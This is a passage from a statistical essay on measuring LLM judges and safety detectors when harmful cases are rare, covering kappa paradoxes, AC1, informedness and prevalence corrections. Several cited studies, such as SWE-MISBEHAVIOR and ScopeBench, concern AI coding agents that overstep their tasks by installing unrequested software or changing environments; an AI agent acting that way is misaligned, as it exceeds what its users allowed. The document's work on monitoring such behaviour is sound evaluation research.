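These indices are calculated from a table that statistics packages print after a logistic regression, the standard model for predicting the probability of a yes/no outcome. The software counts every case with a predicted probability of at least 0.5 as a predicted "yes" and compares the predictions with the true outcomes. When harm is rare, the table often shows no predicted harm.

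Suppose an evaluator fits a logistic regression to the 100,000 conversations, with A's flag as the only predictor. The model predicts the observed rates of harm, which are 31.3% for flagged conversations and 0.1% for unflagged ones. Harm is therefore about 300 times as likely in flagged conversations, but both probabilities are below 0.5, so the table still shows zero harmful conversations found and 99% accuracy, the same as for a model with no predictors.

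At a 1% base rate the odds of harm are 1 to 99, so the evidence has to multiply them by 99 for a case's probability of harm to reach 0.5. A flag from A multiplies the odds by only 45, but a flag from B multiplies them by 500, so the same exercise with B's flag would put cases in the table's predicted-harmful cells. The fitted probabilities are sound in both cases. The 0.5 cutoff minimises errors if a miss and a false alarm count the same, and a user who weighs them differently can change it.

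Fitting the model to an enriched sample changes the table substantially. If half the sample is harmful, the predicted probability of harm for a conversation that A flags is 97.8%, and the table shows that 90% of the harmful conversations are found.

White (2013), in *Logistic regression Model Effectiveness*, shows that a model can have respectable-looking accuracy but predict little or no better than a model with no predictors. In one study of whether 311 students would continue their studies, 79 did not. The full model classified 74.6% of the students correctly, the same as the model with no predictors, which assumed that everyone continued. The full model correctly identified 11 students who left but wrongly predicted that 11 who stayed would leave, so the total number of errors was unchanged. In a second study, of 1,301 students, the full model was 73.8% accurate but reduced the baseline's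 errors only from 364 to 341, or by 6.3%.

In the first study, half of the 22 students the model predicted would leave did leave, compared with 23.5% of the others. The predictions therefore carried some information, though not enough to reduce the number of errors at that cutoff. White goes too far in concluding that the study's variables added no predictive capability.

### The rule that accuracy should beat chance by a quarter

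White also applies a textbook rule of thumb that a useful model's accuracy should be at least 1.25 times proportional chance. In the first student study, proportional chance was 62.1%, so the threshold was 77.6%, and the model missed it. In the second, the threshold was 74.6%, and the model narrowly missed it.

At a 1% base rate, the rule requires an accuracy of 1.25 × 98.02%, or 122.5%, which even a perfect detector can't reach. The rule is impossible to satisfy whenever the rarer class makes up less than about 11.3% of cases. In the comparison of LLM judges by Collot and colleagues, where 8.3% of responses violated the policy, the rule would have required an accuracy of 106%.

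For more balanced classes, the rule is stricter than it looks. Always predicting the more common class never passes it, at any base rate, so a model that passes has also beaten that baseline. The problem arises when the rule multiplies an accuracy that is already close to 100%.

One possible repair is to require that the detector remove at least a quarter of the guesser's errors, which means a corrected score of at least 0.25. A detector can reach that score at any base rate, but whether it does still depends on the choice of guesser. The silent detector would pass with a score of 0.49 if the baseline were proportional chance. If the baseline were always guessing the more common class, a detector could make at most 750 errors in the running example, so B would pass with 599, and A and the silent detector would fail.

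### Tests of significance against chance

Evaluators often report that a classifier performs "significantly better than chance". Neuendorf (2025), in *Discriminant Analysis*, a set of course notes on sorting cases into groups, gives a simple test called Press's Q:

Q = (N − nK)² / (N(K − 1)),

where N is the number of cases, n the number classified correctly and K the number of classes. If the classifier were guessing evenly among the classes, Q would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time, so a higher value counts as significant at the 5% level.

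Press's Q uses the fair-coin baseline, and its formula does not include the class sizes. On 100 conversations, one of them harmful, the silent detector gets 99 right and Q is 96, far above any usual threshold. On the full 100,000, the silent detector has a higher Q than detector A (96,040 against 91,853). Because the formula squares the difference from chance, a two-class detector that is always wrong gets the same Q as a perfect one.

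A significance test is still necessary because luck matters in small samples. Discover's *Machine Learning*, an account of work by Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) on decoding brain signals, explains that a chance level of 50% holds only for an infinitely large sample. Someone tossing a coin gets at least 14 of 20 answers right about 6% of the time, so 70% accuracy on 20 trials is weak evidence that a classifier beats chance. Luck affects the majority-class baseline too. On a random sample of 100 conversations at a 1% base rate, the silent detector has a 37% chance of being right every time, because the sample may contain no harmful conversations.

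A significant result means that the classifier's success would be surprising if it were guessing in the specified way. It doesn't show that the classifier is useful, because with enough cases even a trivial advantage becomes significant. If 1% of conversations were harmful, a detector that flagged 3% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones would miss nearly all the harm, and fewer than one in 60 of its flags would be right. Its link with the labels would still typically be significant at the 5% level on 100,000 conversations, and on a million the p-value would be far below one in a million. Menard makes the same point about linear regression, where a model that explains less than 0.5% of the variance can be highly significant in a large sample.

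Whether a classifier beats chance also depends on the chance baseline. The accuracy of Schlottmann's 314 classifications is 4.53 standard errors above proportional chance, but 1.08 standard errors below the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. The LLM judge that Stamatis and colleagues tested for suicide risk flagged 11 of 600 conversations, including all six risky ones. It made only one error fewer than if it had flagged nothing, which is not a meaningful difference on any test. But if it had placed its 11 flags at random, the probability of covering all six risky conversations would have been less than one in a billion.

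## Cohen's kappa and its rivals when one label dominates

Cohen's kappa is corrected accuracy with the detector's own flag rate as the baseline. Researchers often report it when they compare an LLM judge with human labels. It treats neither party as the authority, so it stays the same if the detector's flags and the reference labels change places. In the vocabulary of agreement,

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

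where observed agreement is accuracy and expected agreement is the guesser's accuracy.

The table gives kappa at three base rates, with each detector's recall and false-positive rate unchanged. At the two lower base rates, nearly all of the expected agreement comes from harmless cases.

| Base rate | Observed agreement, A | Expected agreement, A | Kappa of A | Kappa of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.0% | 50.0% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
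| 1% | 97.9% | 96.2% | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.08 | 0.40 |

A's accuracy rises as harm becomes rarer, while its kappa falls by a factor of eleven. Some algebra shows why:

kappa = 2 × base rate × (1 − base rate) × (recall − false-positive rate) / (1 − expected agreement).

When half the cases are harmful, kappa equals recall minus false-positive rate, or informedness. As harm becomes rarer, the numerator shrinks towards zero along with the base rate. The denominator is the guesser's error rate, which cannot fall much below 2% for A because A flags 2% of harmless conversations at any base rate. B's false-positive rate is 20 times lower, so its kappa falls less as harm becomes rarer. A has the higher kappa at base rates above about 2.3%, and B does below that.

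### High agreement with a low kappa

Two raters label 100 cases and agree on 94. If each calls 50 cases harmful, their kappa is 0.88. If each calls only five harmful, and two of those are the same cases, their kappa is 0.37. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to this effect in 1990 in *High agreement but low kappa*. Khandelwal (2026) explains in *ADVERSABENCH* that when one label dominates, the agreement expected by chance rises towards the observed agreement, and kappa falls sharply even if the raters largely agree on the hard cases.

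Feinstein and Cicchetti's second paradox is that, with the same observed agreement, kappa can be higher when raters differ more in how often they use a label. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 cases. If one says "yes" 60 times and the other 70 times, kappa is 0.13. If the second says "yes" only 30 times, kappa rises to 0.26, because raters who say "yes" at such different rates would agree less often by chance.

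Kappa can be defended against the first paradox. In the example with kappa at 0.37, 92 of the 94 agreements are on harmless cases. The raters agreed on only two of the eight cases that at least one of them called harmful, so the 100 cases contain little evidence that they recognise the same things as harmful. The low kappa correctly reflects this lack of evidence, which the 94% agreement rate obscures.

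The same thing happens with real labels. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied AI coding agents that overstep their task, for example by installing software nobody asked for. They compared three LLM judges with the majority label of three human annotators on 200 agent runs. On "environment integrity" (unnecessary changes to the computer's set-up) and "resource exhaustion" (such as endlessly repeating a failed command), Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the humans on 92.5–98.0% of runs, yet their kappas were −0.01 or −0.02. The researchers call the agreement strong and attribute the kappas to the paradox, since violations were so rare that a few disagreements pushed observed agreement below the level expected by chance.

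The published percentages and kappas are precise enough to recover the counts, assuming that all three judges faced the same human labels. For resource exhaustion, only one set of counts fits, with three violations in the 200 runs:

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Runs flagged | Violations caught, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 93.5% | −0.02 | 10 | 0 |
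| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 0.01 | 105 | 2 |
| A judge that never flags | 98.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the judge with the lowest agreement caught anything, and it flagged more than half of all runs. For environment integrity, the figures imply that the humans found one violation and all three judges missed it. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the humans 99.5% of the time. The near-zero kappas therefore summarized the results accurately, and the high agreement came almost entirely from runs where nothing had gone wrong.

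One or three cases are too few to show that the judges are incapable of finding violations. On 200 cases with one harmful case among them, detector A would typically raise four false alarms. Its kappa would be 0.33 if it caught the harmful case and −0.01 if it missed it. A near-zero kappa from such a sample is a reason to collect more rare cases before relying on the judge.

A good judge can still have a high kappa when labels are skewed. Do and colleagues also asked whether each agent had read the right files, and the less common label applied to about one run in seven. Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the humans 96.5% of the time and had a kappa of 0.85. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both agreed 85.0% of the time, about as often as a judge that always gave the more common label would, and their kappas were 0.08 and −0.01.

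In Khandelwal's study, the rare label was "pass". An automated attacker rewrote prompts until a small language model failed, and three LLM judges decided whether each failure was real. The judges voted "fail" 90–97% of the time. Pairs of judges agreed on 80–87% of responses, with kappas from −0.05 to −0.11. These figures are consistent with the pilot's 30 prompts but impossible with the 45 that the paper states. With 30 prompts, the judges must have cast seven "pass" votes in total, and no two judges passed the same response. Khandelwal recommends treating a near-zero kappa as a sign of skewed labels and reporting disagreement by type of task. That breakdown is informative here because the panel split on five instruction-following prompts, two tool-use prompts and no reasoning prompts.

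### Scott's pi, Krippendorff's alpha, PABAK and AC1

Several rival measures use kappa's formula with a different expected agreement. In the table below, *p* is the share of "harmful" labels when the detector's flags and the reference labels are pooled. It equals the average of the base rate and the flag rate, which is 1.94% for detector A. The scores are for the running example at a 1% base rate.

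| Measure | Expected agreement | Detector A | Detector B | Silent detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | from the two separate rates | 0.456 | 0.623 | 0 |
| Scott's pi | *p*² + (1 − *p*)² | 0.453 | 0.622 | −0.005 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | as pi, with a small-sample correction | 0.453 | 0.622 | −0.005 |
| PABAK | 1/2 | 0.958 | 0.988 | 0.980 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2*p*(1 − *p*) | 0.978 | 0.994 | 0.990 |

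*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains that kappa allows the two raters to label items "harmful" at different rates, whereas Scott's pi assumes they share one rate. Kappa and pi barely differ when the two rates are close or when harm is rare.

Krippendorff's alpha imagines drawing two labels from the pool without putting the first one back. If the pool holds *n* labels, of which *h* say "harmful" and *s* say "harmless", expected agreement is

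(*h*(*h* − 1) + *s*(*s* − 1)) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

The correction is negligible on 100,000 conversations, but it would change the lowest score from −0.11 to −0.09 on 30 of Khandelwal's responses. Researchers choose alpha mainly because it also handles more than two raters, missing labels and ordered categories.

PABAK (prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa) equals 2 × accuracy − 1 when there are two labels, which is accuracy corrected for the agreement expected from a fair coin. It is also the kappa of a hypothetical table in which the two kinds of agreement are equally common, and so are the two kinds of error. Detector A caught 900 harmful conversations and correctly left 97,020 harmless ones alone. PABAK averages these two counts, and likewise the two error counts, as if A had caught 48,960 harmful conversations and missed 1,040. This removes the rarity of harm, which was the reason for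 correcting accuracy.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which defines chance agreement differently from kappa. It assumes that raters guess on only some of the cases and that their guesses agree half the time. It estimates the share of guessed cases from how evenly the labels are split, using the formula 4*p*(1 − *p*). This share is 100% when the two labels are equally common and close to zero when one dominates. Chance agreement is half of this share, so it cannot exceed 50%, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes. For detector A, chance agreement is 3.8% under AC1 and 96.2% under kappa.

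With two labels, AC1's expected agreement is one minus that of Scott's pi. So AC1 subtracts the rate at which two randomly drawn labels would disagree.

### Testing the advice to switch to AC1

Methodological papers often recommend AC1 because it avoids the paradox. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, compared the two measures on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients. Researchers who evaluate LLMs have since adopted AC1.

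In the running example, switching from kappa to AC1 or PABAK undoes the correction for chance. AC1 is 0.978 for detector A and 0.990 for the silent detector, while PABAK is 0.958 and 0.980. Both measures rank detector B first, the silent detector second and A last, the same order as raw accuracy.

Suppose two raters each flag a random 1% of conversations without reading any. They agree 98.02% of the time, which is the agreement kappa's formula attributes to chance, so their kappa is zero. Chance agreement in AC1's formula is only 1.98%, so their AC1 is 0.980. That is slightly higher than A's AC1, although A catches 90% of the harm.

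Stamatis and colleagues tested a suicide-risk judge that missed none of the risky conversations. Its kappa is 0.70, while a judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0. The two judges' AC1 scores are 0.991 and 0.990, so AC1 barely reflects whether a judge found anyone at risk.

AC1 also depends on the base rate. With the same recall and false-positive rate, detector B's AC1 is 0.53 when half the cases are harmful and 0.994 when 1% are. AC1 rises as harm becomes rarer, while kappa eventually falls. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, which checks patients' reports to the Norwegian tonsil surgery register, nevertheless states that unbalanced prevalence does not affect AC1. A high score for a rare label is reassuring, which may partly explain AC1's reputation for stability.

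The two measures rest on different explanations for lopsided labels. AC1 is based on the assumption that lopsided labels are a sign that most cases were easy and few raters guessed. That may be reasonable for trained annotators who are known to have read every case, but it is a poor assumption for a detector under test. A detector that always gives the common label also produces lopsided labels, and the evaluation is supposed to distinguish it from one that classifies cases well.

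Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, make AC1 their main measure for LLMs that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. Humans had marked 27% of the query–document pairs as relevant in one collection and 15% in the other. When the researchers grouped similar pairs into clusters, kappa fell towards zero in the clusters where one label was most dominant, while AC1 still varied. They take this as evidence for AC1, but a low kappa may only mean that a cluster had few relevant documents to detect. They then use differences in AC1 between clusters to find queries that LLMs judge badly, though part of any such difference can come from the mix of labels, as it does for detector B.

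*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tests whether LLM judges favour answers that display citations. Two people checked the test pairs, and the paper reports their raw agreement, PABAK and AC1. It omits kappa because kappa falls sharply when one label is much more common. On 200 pairs meant to be equivalent, the annotators agreed 92.0% of the time, with a PABAK of 0.840 and an AC1 of 0.918. Both called 183 pairs equivalent. None of the three figures shows that they gave the same label to only one of the other 17 pairs, where at least one annotator saw a difference.

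By contrast, the annotators agreed on all 100 pairs behind the paper's main argument, and they gave nine of those pairs a label other than the most common one, so kappa, like raw agreement, would have been 1. Reporting kappa would have shown where the researchers' evidence was weak without making their strong evidence look any weaker.

In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) used LLMs to select papers for literature reviews. Human reviewers had included 12% of the 34,528 candidates. The mean AC1 between LLMs was 0.830, but two models that each included a random 12% would have an AC1 of 0.73. Against the human decisions, the eight newest models had an average Matthews correlation (the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables) of only 0.365. The 0.830 and the 0.365 can both be right, because only the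 second compares the models with people. Huotala and colleagues warn that LLMs may agree because they make the same mistakes.

### Why verbal labels do not carry over

Many papers describe kappa values in words using a scale by Landis and Koch. It calls agreement slight for values up to 0.20, fair for 0.21–0.40, moderate for 0.41–0.60, substantial for 0.61–0.80 and almost perfect for anything higher. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

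On this scale, detector A's agreement with the reference labels is almost perfect at a 50% base rate, moderate at 1% and slight at 0.1%. Detector B's is moderate at 50%, substantial at 1% and fair at 0.1%. These ratings change with the base rate even though the detectors stay the same, and at 1% detector B gets the higher rating despite missing half the harmful cases. A label such as "substantial" means little without the base rate, and using a minimum kappa from another field can lead evaluators to reject a useful detector or accept a poor one.

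The effect appears in real data at much milder imbalances. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) had the language model GPT-5-Nano judge prompt–response pairs against a written safety policy and compared its verdicts with human labels on two datasets.

| Dataset | Cases | Agreement | Kappa | Implied expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16,422 | 91.95% | 0.838 | 50% |
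| WildGuardMix | 11,708 | 92.98% | 0.766 | 70% |

The judge agreed with people slightly more often on WildGuardMix than on PKU-SafeRLHF, but its kappa is lower there, falling from "almost perfect" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. The last column comes from rearranging the kappa formula. Expected agreement of 70% implies that one label made up roughly 82% of WildGuardMix, whereas the two labels were about equally common in PKU-SafeRLHF. A random guesser makes fewer errors when one label is that common, so the judge's 7% error rate is a smaller improvement over chance. AC1 would rank WildGuardMix higher, at about 0.90 compared with 0.84 for PKU-SafeRLHF.

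Neither kappa is a good guide to how the judge would do on ordinary traffic. If the judge were right about 92% of harmful cases and 92% of harmless ones, which is consistent with the PKU-SafeRLHF figures, its kappa at a 1% base rate would be about 0.17, or "slight" agreement.

The Landis and Koch labels suit AC1 even less, since the silent detector's 0.990 would count as almost perfect agreement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls the scale inappropriate for AC1 because AC1 and kappa are not comparable. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth lines in children's teeth, notes that AC1 has no agreed thresholds and reports kappa alongside it.

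Researchers still use labels such as "substantial" to describe agreement, though not always consistently. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, chose AC1 because some of the tactics they labelled were much rarer than others. They call an average AC1 of 0.678 among their three experts "substantial", but a chart in the same paper puts the threshold for substantial agreement at 0.80. The Norwegian tonsil study applies one scale to both kappa and AC1, and relies on AC1 and raw agreement when the two measures differ.

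### Reporting agreement on each kind of case

Evaluators can avoid most of these difficulties by reporting agreement separately for harmful and harmless cases. When one party supplies the reference labels, this means reporting recall and specificity, along with the counts behind each. A detector that never flags anything would then show zero recall alongside its perfect specificity, which makes its failure clear.

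When neither party is the authority, as with two human raters or two LLM judges, a symmetrical version is more suitable:

agreement on harmful = 2 × both say harmful / (2 × both say harmful + disagreements).

Agreement on harmless cases uses the same formula, with "both say harmless" replacing "both say harmful". Agreement between A and the reference labels is 0.46 on harmful cases and 0.99 on harmless ones. For the silent detector, it is 0 on harmful cases and 0.995 on harmless ones. For the two judges with the lowest kappa in Khandelwal's study, agreement works out to 0.89 on "fail" and zero on "pass".

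Agreement on harmful cases equals F1, and when harm is rare it is almost the same as kappa (0.464 against 0.456 for A, 0.625 against 0.623 for B). So kappa remains a reasonable single-number summary, as long as the evaluator reports the base rate and compares detectors only on the same cases. If the sample was enriched with harmful cases, the evaluator needs to recalculate kappa at the real base rate, using the formula with recall and false-positive rate. Errors in the human labels also limit the kappa that even a perfect detector can reach.

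Above all, evaluators should publish the four counts of the error table, because readers can use them to compute every measure in this section, along with confidence intervals. For Do and colleagues' judges, the counts would have shown that the high agreement was measured on data with only four violations, and that the judge they chose for their benchmark caught none of them.

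## Informedness, balanced accuracy and estimates of how often harm occurs

Kappa falls as harm becomes rarer, even when the detector stays the same. Informedness avoids this by measuring each class separately:

informedness = recall − false-positive rate.

Detector A scores 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, detector B scores 0.499 and the silent detector scores 0. A perfect detector scores 1. Random flagging scores 0 at any flag rate, because it flags the same share of harmful and harmless cases. A negative score means the detector flags a larger share of harmless cases than of harmful ones.

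Medical statisticians call the measure Youden's J, after W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950. Peirce applied the same measure to Finley's tornado forecasts. In Peirce's interpretation, A behaves like a detector that is always right on 88% of conversations and flags a random sixth of the rest.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, which puts the same information on another scale:

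balanced accuracy = (informedness + 1) / 2.

A has a balanced accuracy of 0.94, B 0.75 and the silent detector 0.50. Balanced accuracy and informedness always rank detectors in the same order. Every uninformed guesser has a balanced accuracy of 0.50, whatever share of cases it flags, so there is only one baseline to use when correcting for chance. The corrected score, which is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) for A, equals informedness.

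In terms of the error table,

informedness = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / ((TP + FN) × (FP + TN)).

If a sample contains *k* times as many harmless cases, FP and TN both grow *k*-fold. The numerator and the denominator do too, so their ratio stays the same. A therefore scores 0.88 on both the 100,000 conversations and the enriched sample of 500 harmful and 500 harmless ones. The base rate still affects how precisely a random sample can measure informedness. With 30 harmful cases, the interval for recall is wide, which makes the interval for informedness wide as well.

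Informedness gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false-positive rate, so a high score doesn't guarantee a manageable review queue. In the running example, a point of recall is 10 harmful conversations and a point of false-positive rate is 990 false alarms. A detector with a recall of 1.00 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 would score 0.90, slightly above A, although 9,900 of its 10,900 flags would be false alarms.

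### How a judge shrinks the difference between two models

Developers often use an LLM judge to estimate how often a model misbehaves, so that they can compare it with another model. Collot and colleagues, who work at Meta, argue that informedness is the right measure for choosing a judge for this purpose. If a share *x* of a model's responses is harmful, the judge flags

flag rate = recall × *x* + false-positive rate × (1 − *x*) = false-positive rate + informedness × *x*.

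This is a straight line whose slope is the judge's informedness. When the same judge assesses two models, the false-positive rate cancels out of the comparison:

difference in flag rates = informedness × difference in harm rates.

Suppose one model is harmful in 1% of conversations and another in 2%, a gap of 1 percentage point. Detector A flags 2.88% of the first model's conversations and 3.76% of the second's, which shrinks the gap to 0.88 points. Detector B flags 0.60% and 1.10%, which shrinks it to 0.50.

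The researchers recommend reporting balanced accuracy because people find its scale more familiar. They reject kappa for this purpose because they consider a correction for chance irrelevant when the true labels are known. On their test set with 8.3% violations, the judge with the higher recall had an informedness of 0.61 and a balanced accuracy of 0.81. The more cautious judge scored higher on accuracy and F1, but had an informedness of 0.49 and a balanced accuracy of 0.75.

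They also simulated 100,000 choices between judges. Each scenario had three judges and five models. The best judge was the one whose flag rates put the most pairs of models in the right order. The researchers computed each measure on a separate labelled set and counted how often choosing by that measure gave the best judge.

| Measure used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
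|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (F1 averaged over both classes) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

These results depend on the kinds of judge in the simulation. The researchers drew recall and false-positive rate independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The average simulated judge thus flagged half of all harmless responses, half of the judges were worse than guessing, and only one in 50 had a false-positive rate as low as A's. The models' harm rates ranged evenly from 1% to 50%, so two models differed by 16 points on average. (The main text gives 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results.)

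In another test, harmful cases made up only 0.5–5% of the labelled set. Balanced accuracy still had the smallest loss, and the loss from using accuracy was more than twice as large as with a balanced set. But this test varied the labelled set used to choose the judge, not the harm rates of the models being compared.

### Sampling noise when harm is rare

A judge that labelled an unlimited number of responses would put the models in the right order if its informedness were above zero at all, because a rising straight line preserves order. Shrinking the gap matters only because noise can more easily hide a small gap. The amount of noise also differs between judges. A flag is a yes/no variable with a standard deviation of √(flag rate × (1 − flag rate)), so a judge that rarely flags anything produces a steadier flag rate. The power to separate two similar models therefore depends on

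informedness / √(flag rate × (1 − flag rate)).

| Base rate | Detector A | Detector B | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 5.3 | 6.5 | 10.1 |
| 0.1% | 6.2 | 12.9 | 31.6 |

At a 1% base rate, B distinguishes similar models better than A does, although its informedness is much lower. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harm from 1% to 1.5% at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 24,400 conversations per model with A, 18,100 with B and 7,700 with a perfect detector. Most of A's flags are false alarms, which add noise. A does better only at base rates above about 2.3%.

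Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a formula for the squared correlation between a judge's labels and human labels:

correlation² = informedness² × base rate × (1 − base rate) / (flag rate × (1 − flag rate)).

At a fixed base rate, the power ratio is therefore proportional to this correlation, which is the Matthews correlation.

The same calculation weakens the examples that Collot and colleagues use. On the test set with 8.3% violations, the power ratio is 1.55 for the judge with the higher recall and 1.53 for the cautious judge, which is practically a tie. Below a base rate of about 7%, the cautious judge has the higher power ratio. In their second example, the base rate is 20%. One judge has a recall of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, and the other has a recall of 0.20 and no false alarms. Balanced accuracy is higher for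 the first judge (0.61 versus 0.60), and Collot and colleagues call that judge the correct choice. But the power ratio is 0.88 for the first judge and 1.02 for the second, so the second separates similar models better. This holds at any base rate below about 62%.

The simulation was very unlikely to reveal this problem because its judges varied so widely in informedness, from strongly negative to nearly perfect, that differences in noise seldom determined which was best. Developers usually choose between judges that all have fairly low false-positive rates. Among such judges, a small difference in false-positive rate can matter more than a large difference in recall.

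### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A flag rate is not an estimate of how often harm occurs. A flags 2.88% of conversations when 1% are harmful, and it would flag 2% if none were. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that runs the straight line backwards:

estimated base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / informedness.

For detector A the steps are:

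1. Start with the flag rate, 2.88%.
2. Subtract the false-positive rate, 2.00%, which leaves 0.88%.
3. Divide by the informedness, 0.88, which gives 1.0%.

The calculation is exact if recall and the false-positive rate are, but evaluators have to estimate both from human labels. If they put A's specificity at 0.985 instead of 0.98, the estimate becomes (2.88% − 1.50%) / 0.885, or about 1.6%. If they put it at 0.975, the estimate is about 0.4%. An error in recall has much less effect. Putting recall at 0.85 instead of 0.90 changes the estimate only from 1.00% to 1.06%.

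A small error in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate by the error times (1 − base rate) / informedness, and a small error in recall shifts it by the error times base rate / informedness. At a 1% base rate, an error in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in recall. Shen and colleagues derive the same ratio for a related estimator and conclude that accurate false-positive rates matter most for modern language models, which rarely fail.

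The problem grows as harm becomes rarer. At a 0.1% base rate, an error of 0.1 percentage points in A's false-positive rate can more than double the estimate. *Counting the Uncounted*, the study of pregnancies in police crash reports, calls corrected counts meaningless at such base rates unless specificity is nearly perfect.

The correction can also return a negative rate if the flag rate is below the estimated false-positive rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an LLM judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the estimate of specificity came from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

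*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find pairs of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The judge wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2% (Wilson interval about 1% to 9%). The researchers therefore set the corrected rate of similar pairs to zero whenever the judge flagged less than 3.2% of pairs. A zero obtained this way is weak evidence that similar pairs are absent.

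Developers sometimes need to show that the harm rate is below a limit, rather than estimate the rate itself. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the harm limit into a limit on the flag rate, equal to the false-positive rate + informedness × the harm limit. For A, a harm limit of 2% becomes a flag limit of 3.76%. A harm limit of 0.1% becomes 2.09%, barely above the 2% that A flags when nothing is harmful.

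*ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents stay within their authorised boundaries, first counts the violations that a program can verify without a judge. It uses a judge, which tends to flag too much, only for some of the remaining runs. It reports the uncorrected figures as its main result and the corrected ones as a sensitivity analysis.

### Intervals, and when human labels alone do better

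Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the flag rate and the judge's error rates. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected estimate is

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *b*)² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₀ + *b*² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / informedness²,

where *f* is the flag rate on *n* conversations, *b* the estimated base rate, *s* the specificity measured on *m*₀ harmless cases and *r* the recall measured on *m*₁ harmful cases.

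Suppose detector A labels 100,000 conversations, and the evaluator measures its error rates on 500 harmful and 500 harmless cases. The estimated rate of harm is 1.0%, with a 95% margin of about 1.4 points, so any rate from 0 to 2.4% remains plausible. More than 99% of the variance comes from the specificity term, so labelling another million conversations with the detector would hardly narrow the margin.

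Moving human labels to harmless cases helps. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for dividing a labelling budget, which for A gives about 15 harmless cases for every harmful one. With this split, the same 1,000 labels reduce the margin to about 1.0 point.

The researchers tested their interval in simulations of a judge with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Across 10,000 repetitions, the interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time, whereas an interval based on the raw flag rate almost never did, except at a few base rates. These tests show that the interval represents the uncertainty accurately, but not that the uncertainty is small.

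An evaluator with a budget for human labels could also skip the judge, label a random sample and count the harmful cases. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using, assuming it can label unlimited cases for free. A judge with equal recall and specificity needs an informedness above about 0.71 to be worth using. Even a judge with 95% recall and 95% specificity beats human labels alone only when the base rate is between about 6% and 94%. By the same condition, A becomes worthwhile at a base rate of about 2.9%, and B never does because it misses too much harm.

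None of the seven judges tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses, but one did on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. Preference judgements are close to evenly split, which is the most favourable setting for the correction, while rare harm is the least favourable.

### Prediction-powered estimates

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the labelled sample differently. It measures how far the judge's flag rate differs from the true harm rate in that sample, and subtracts the difference from the flag rate on the full traffic:

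estimate = flag rate on all traffic − (flag rate in labelled sample − harm rate in labelled sample).

In a random sample of 3,000 conversations with 30 harmful ones, A might catch 27 and raise 59 false alarms. It would then flag 2.87% of the sample, 1.87 percentage points more than the 1.00% that is harmful. Subtracting this excess from the 2.88% flagged in all traffic gives an estimated harm rate of 1.01%.

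A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and lets the judge adjust them:

estimate = harm rate in labelled sample + λ × (flag rate on all traffic − flag rate in labelled sample).

The weight λ depends on how closely the flags follow the labels, and in this example it is about 0.30 for A and 0.81 for B. If flagged conversations make up a larger share of the sample than of the traffic, the sample probably also contains too many harmful ones, so the adjustment lowers the estimate.

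The next table gives approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, when the true base rate is 1%, humans have labelled 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, and only the detector has labelled a further 100,000.

| Method | With detector A | With detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.36 | ±0.36 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.59 | ±0.43 |
| PPI | ±0.52 | ±0.28 |
| PPI++ | ±0.31 | ±0.28 |

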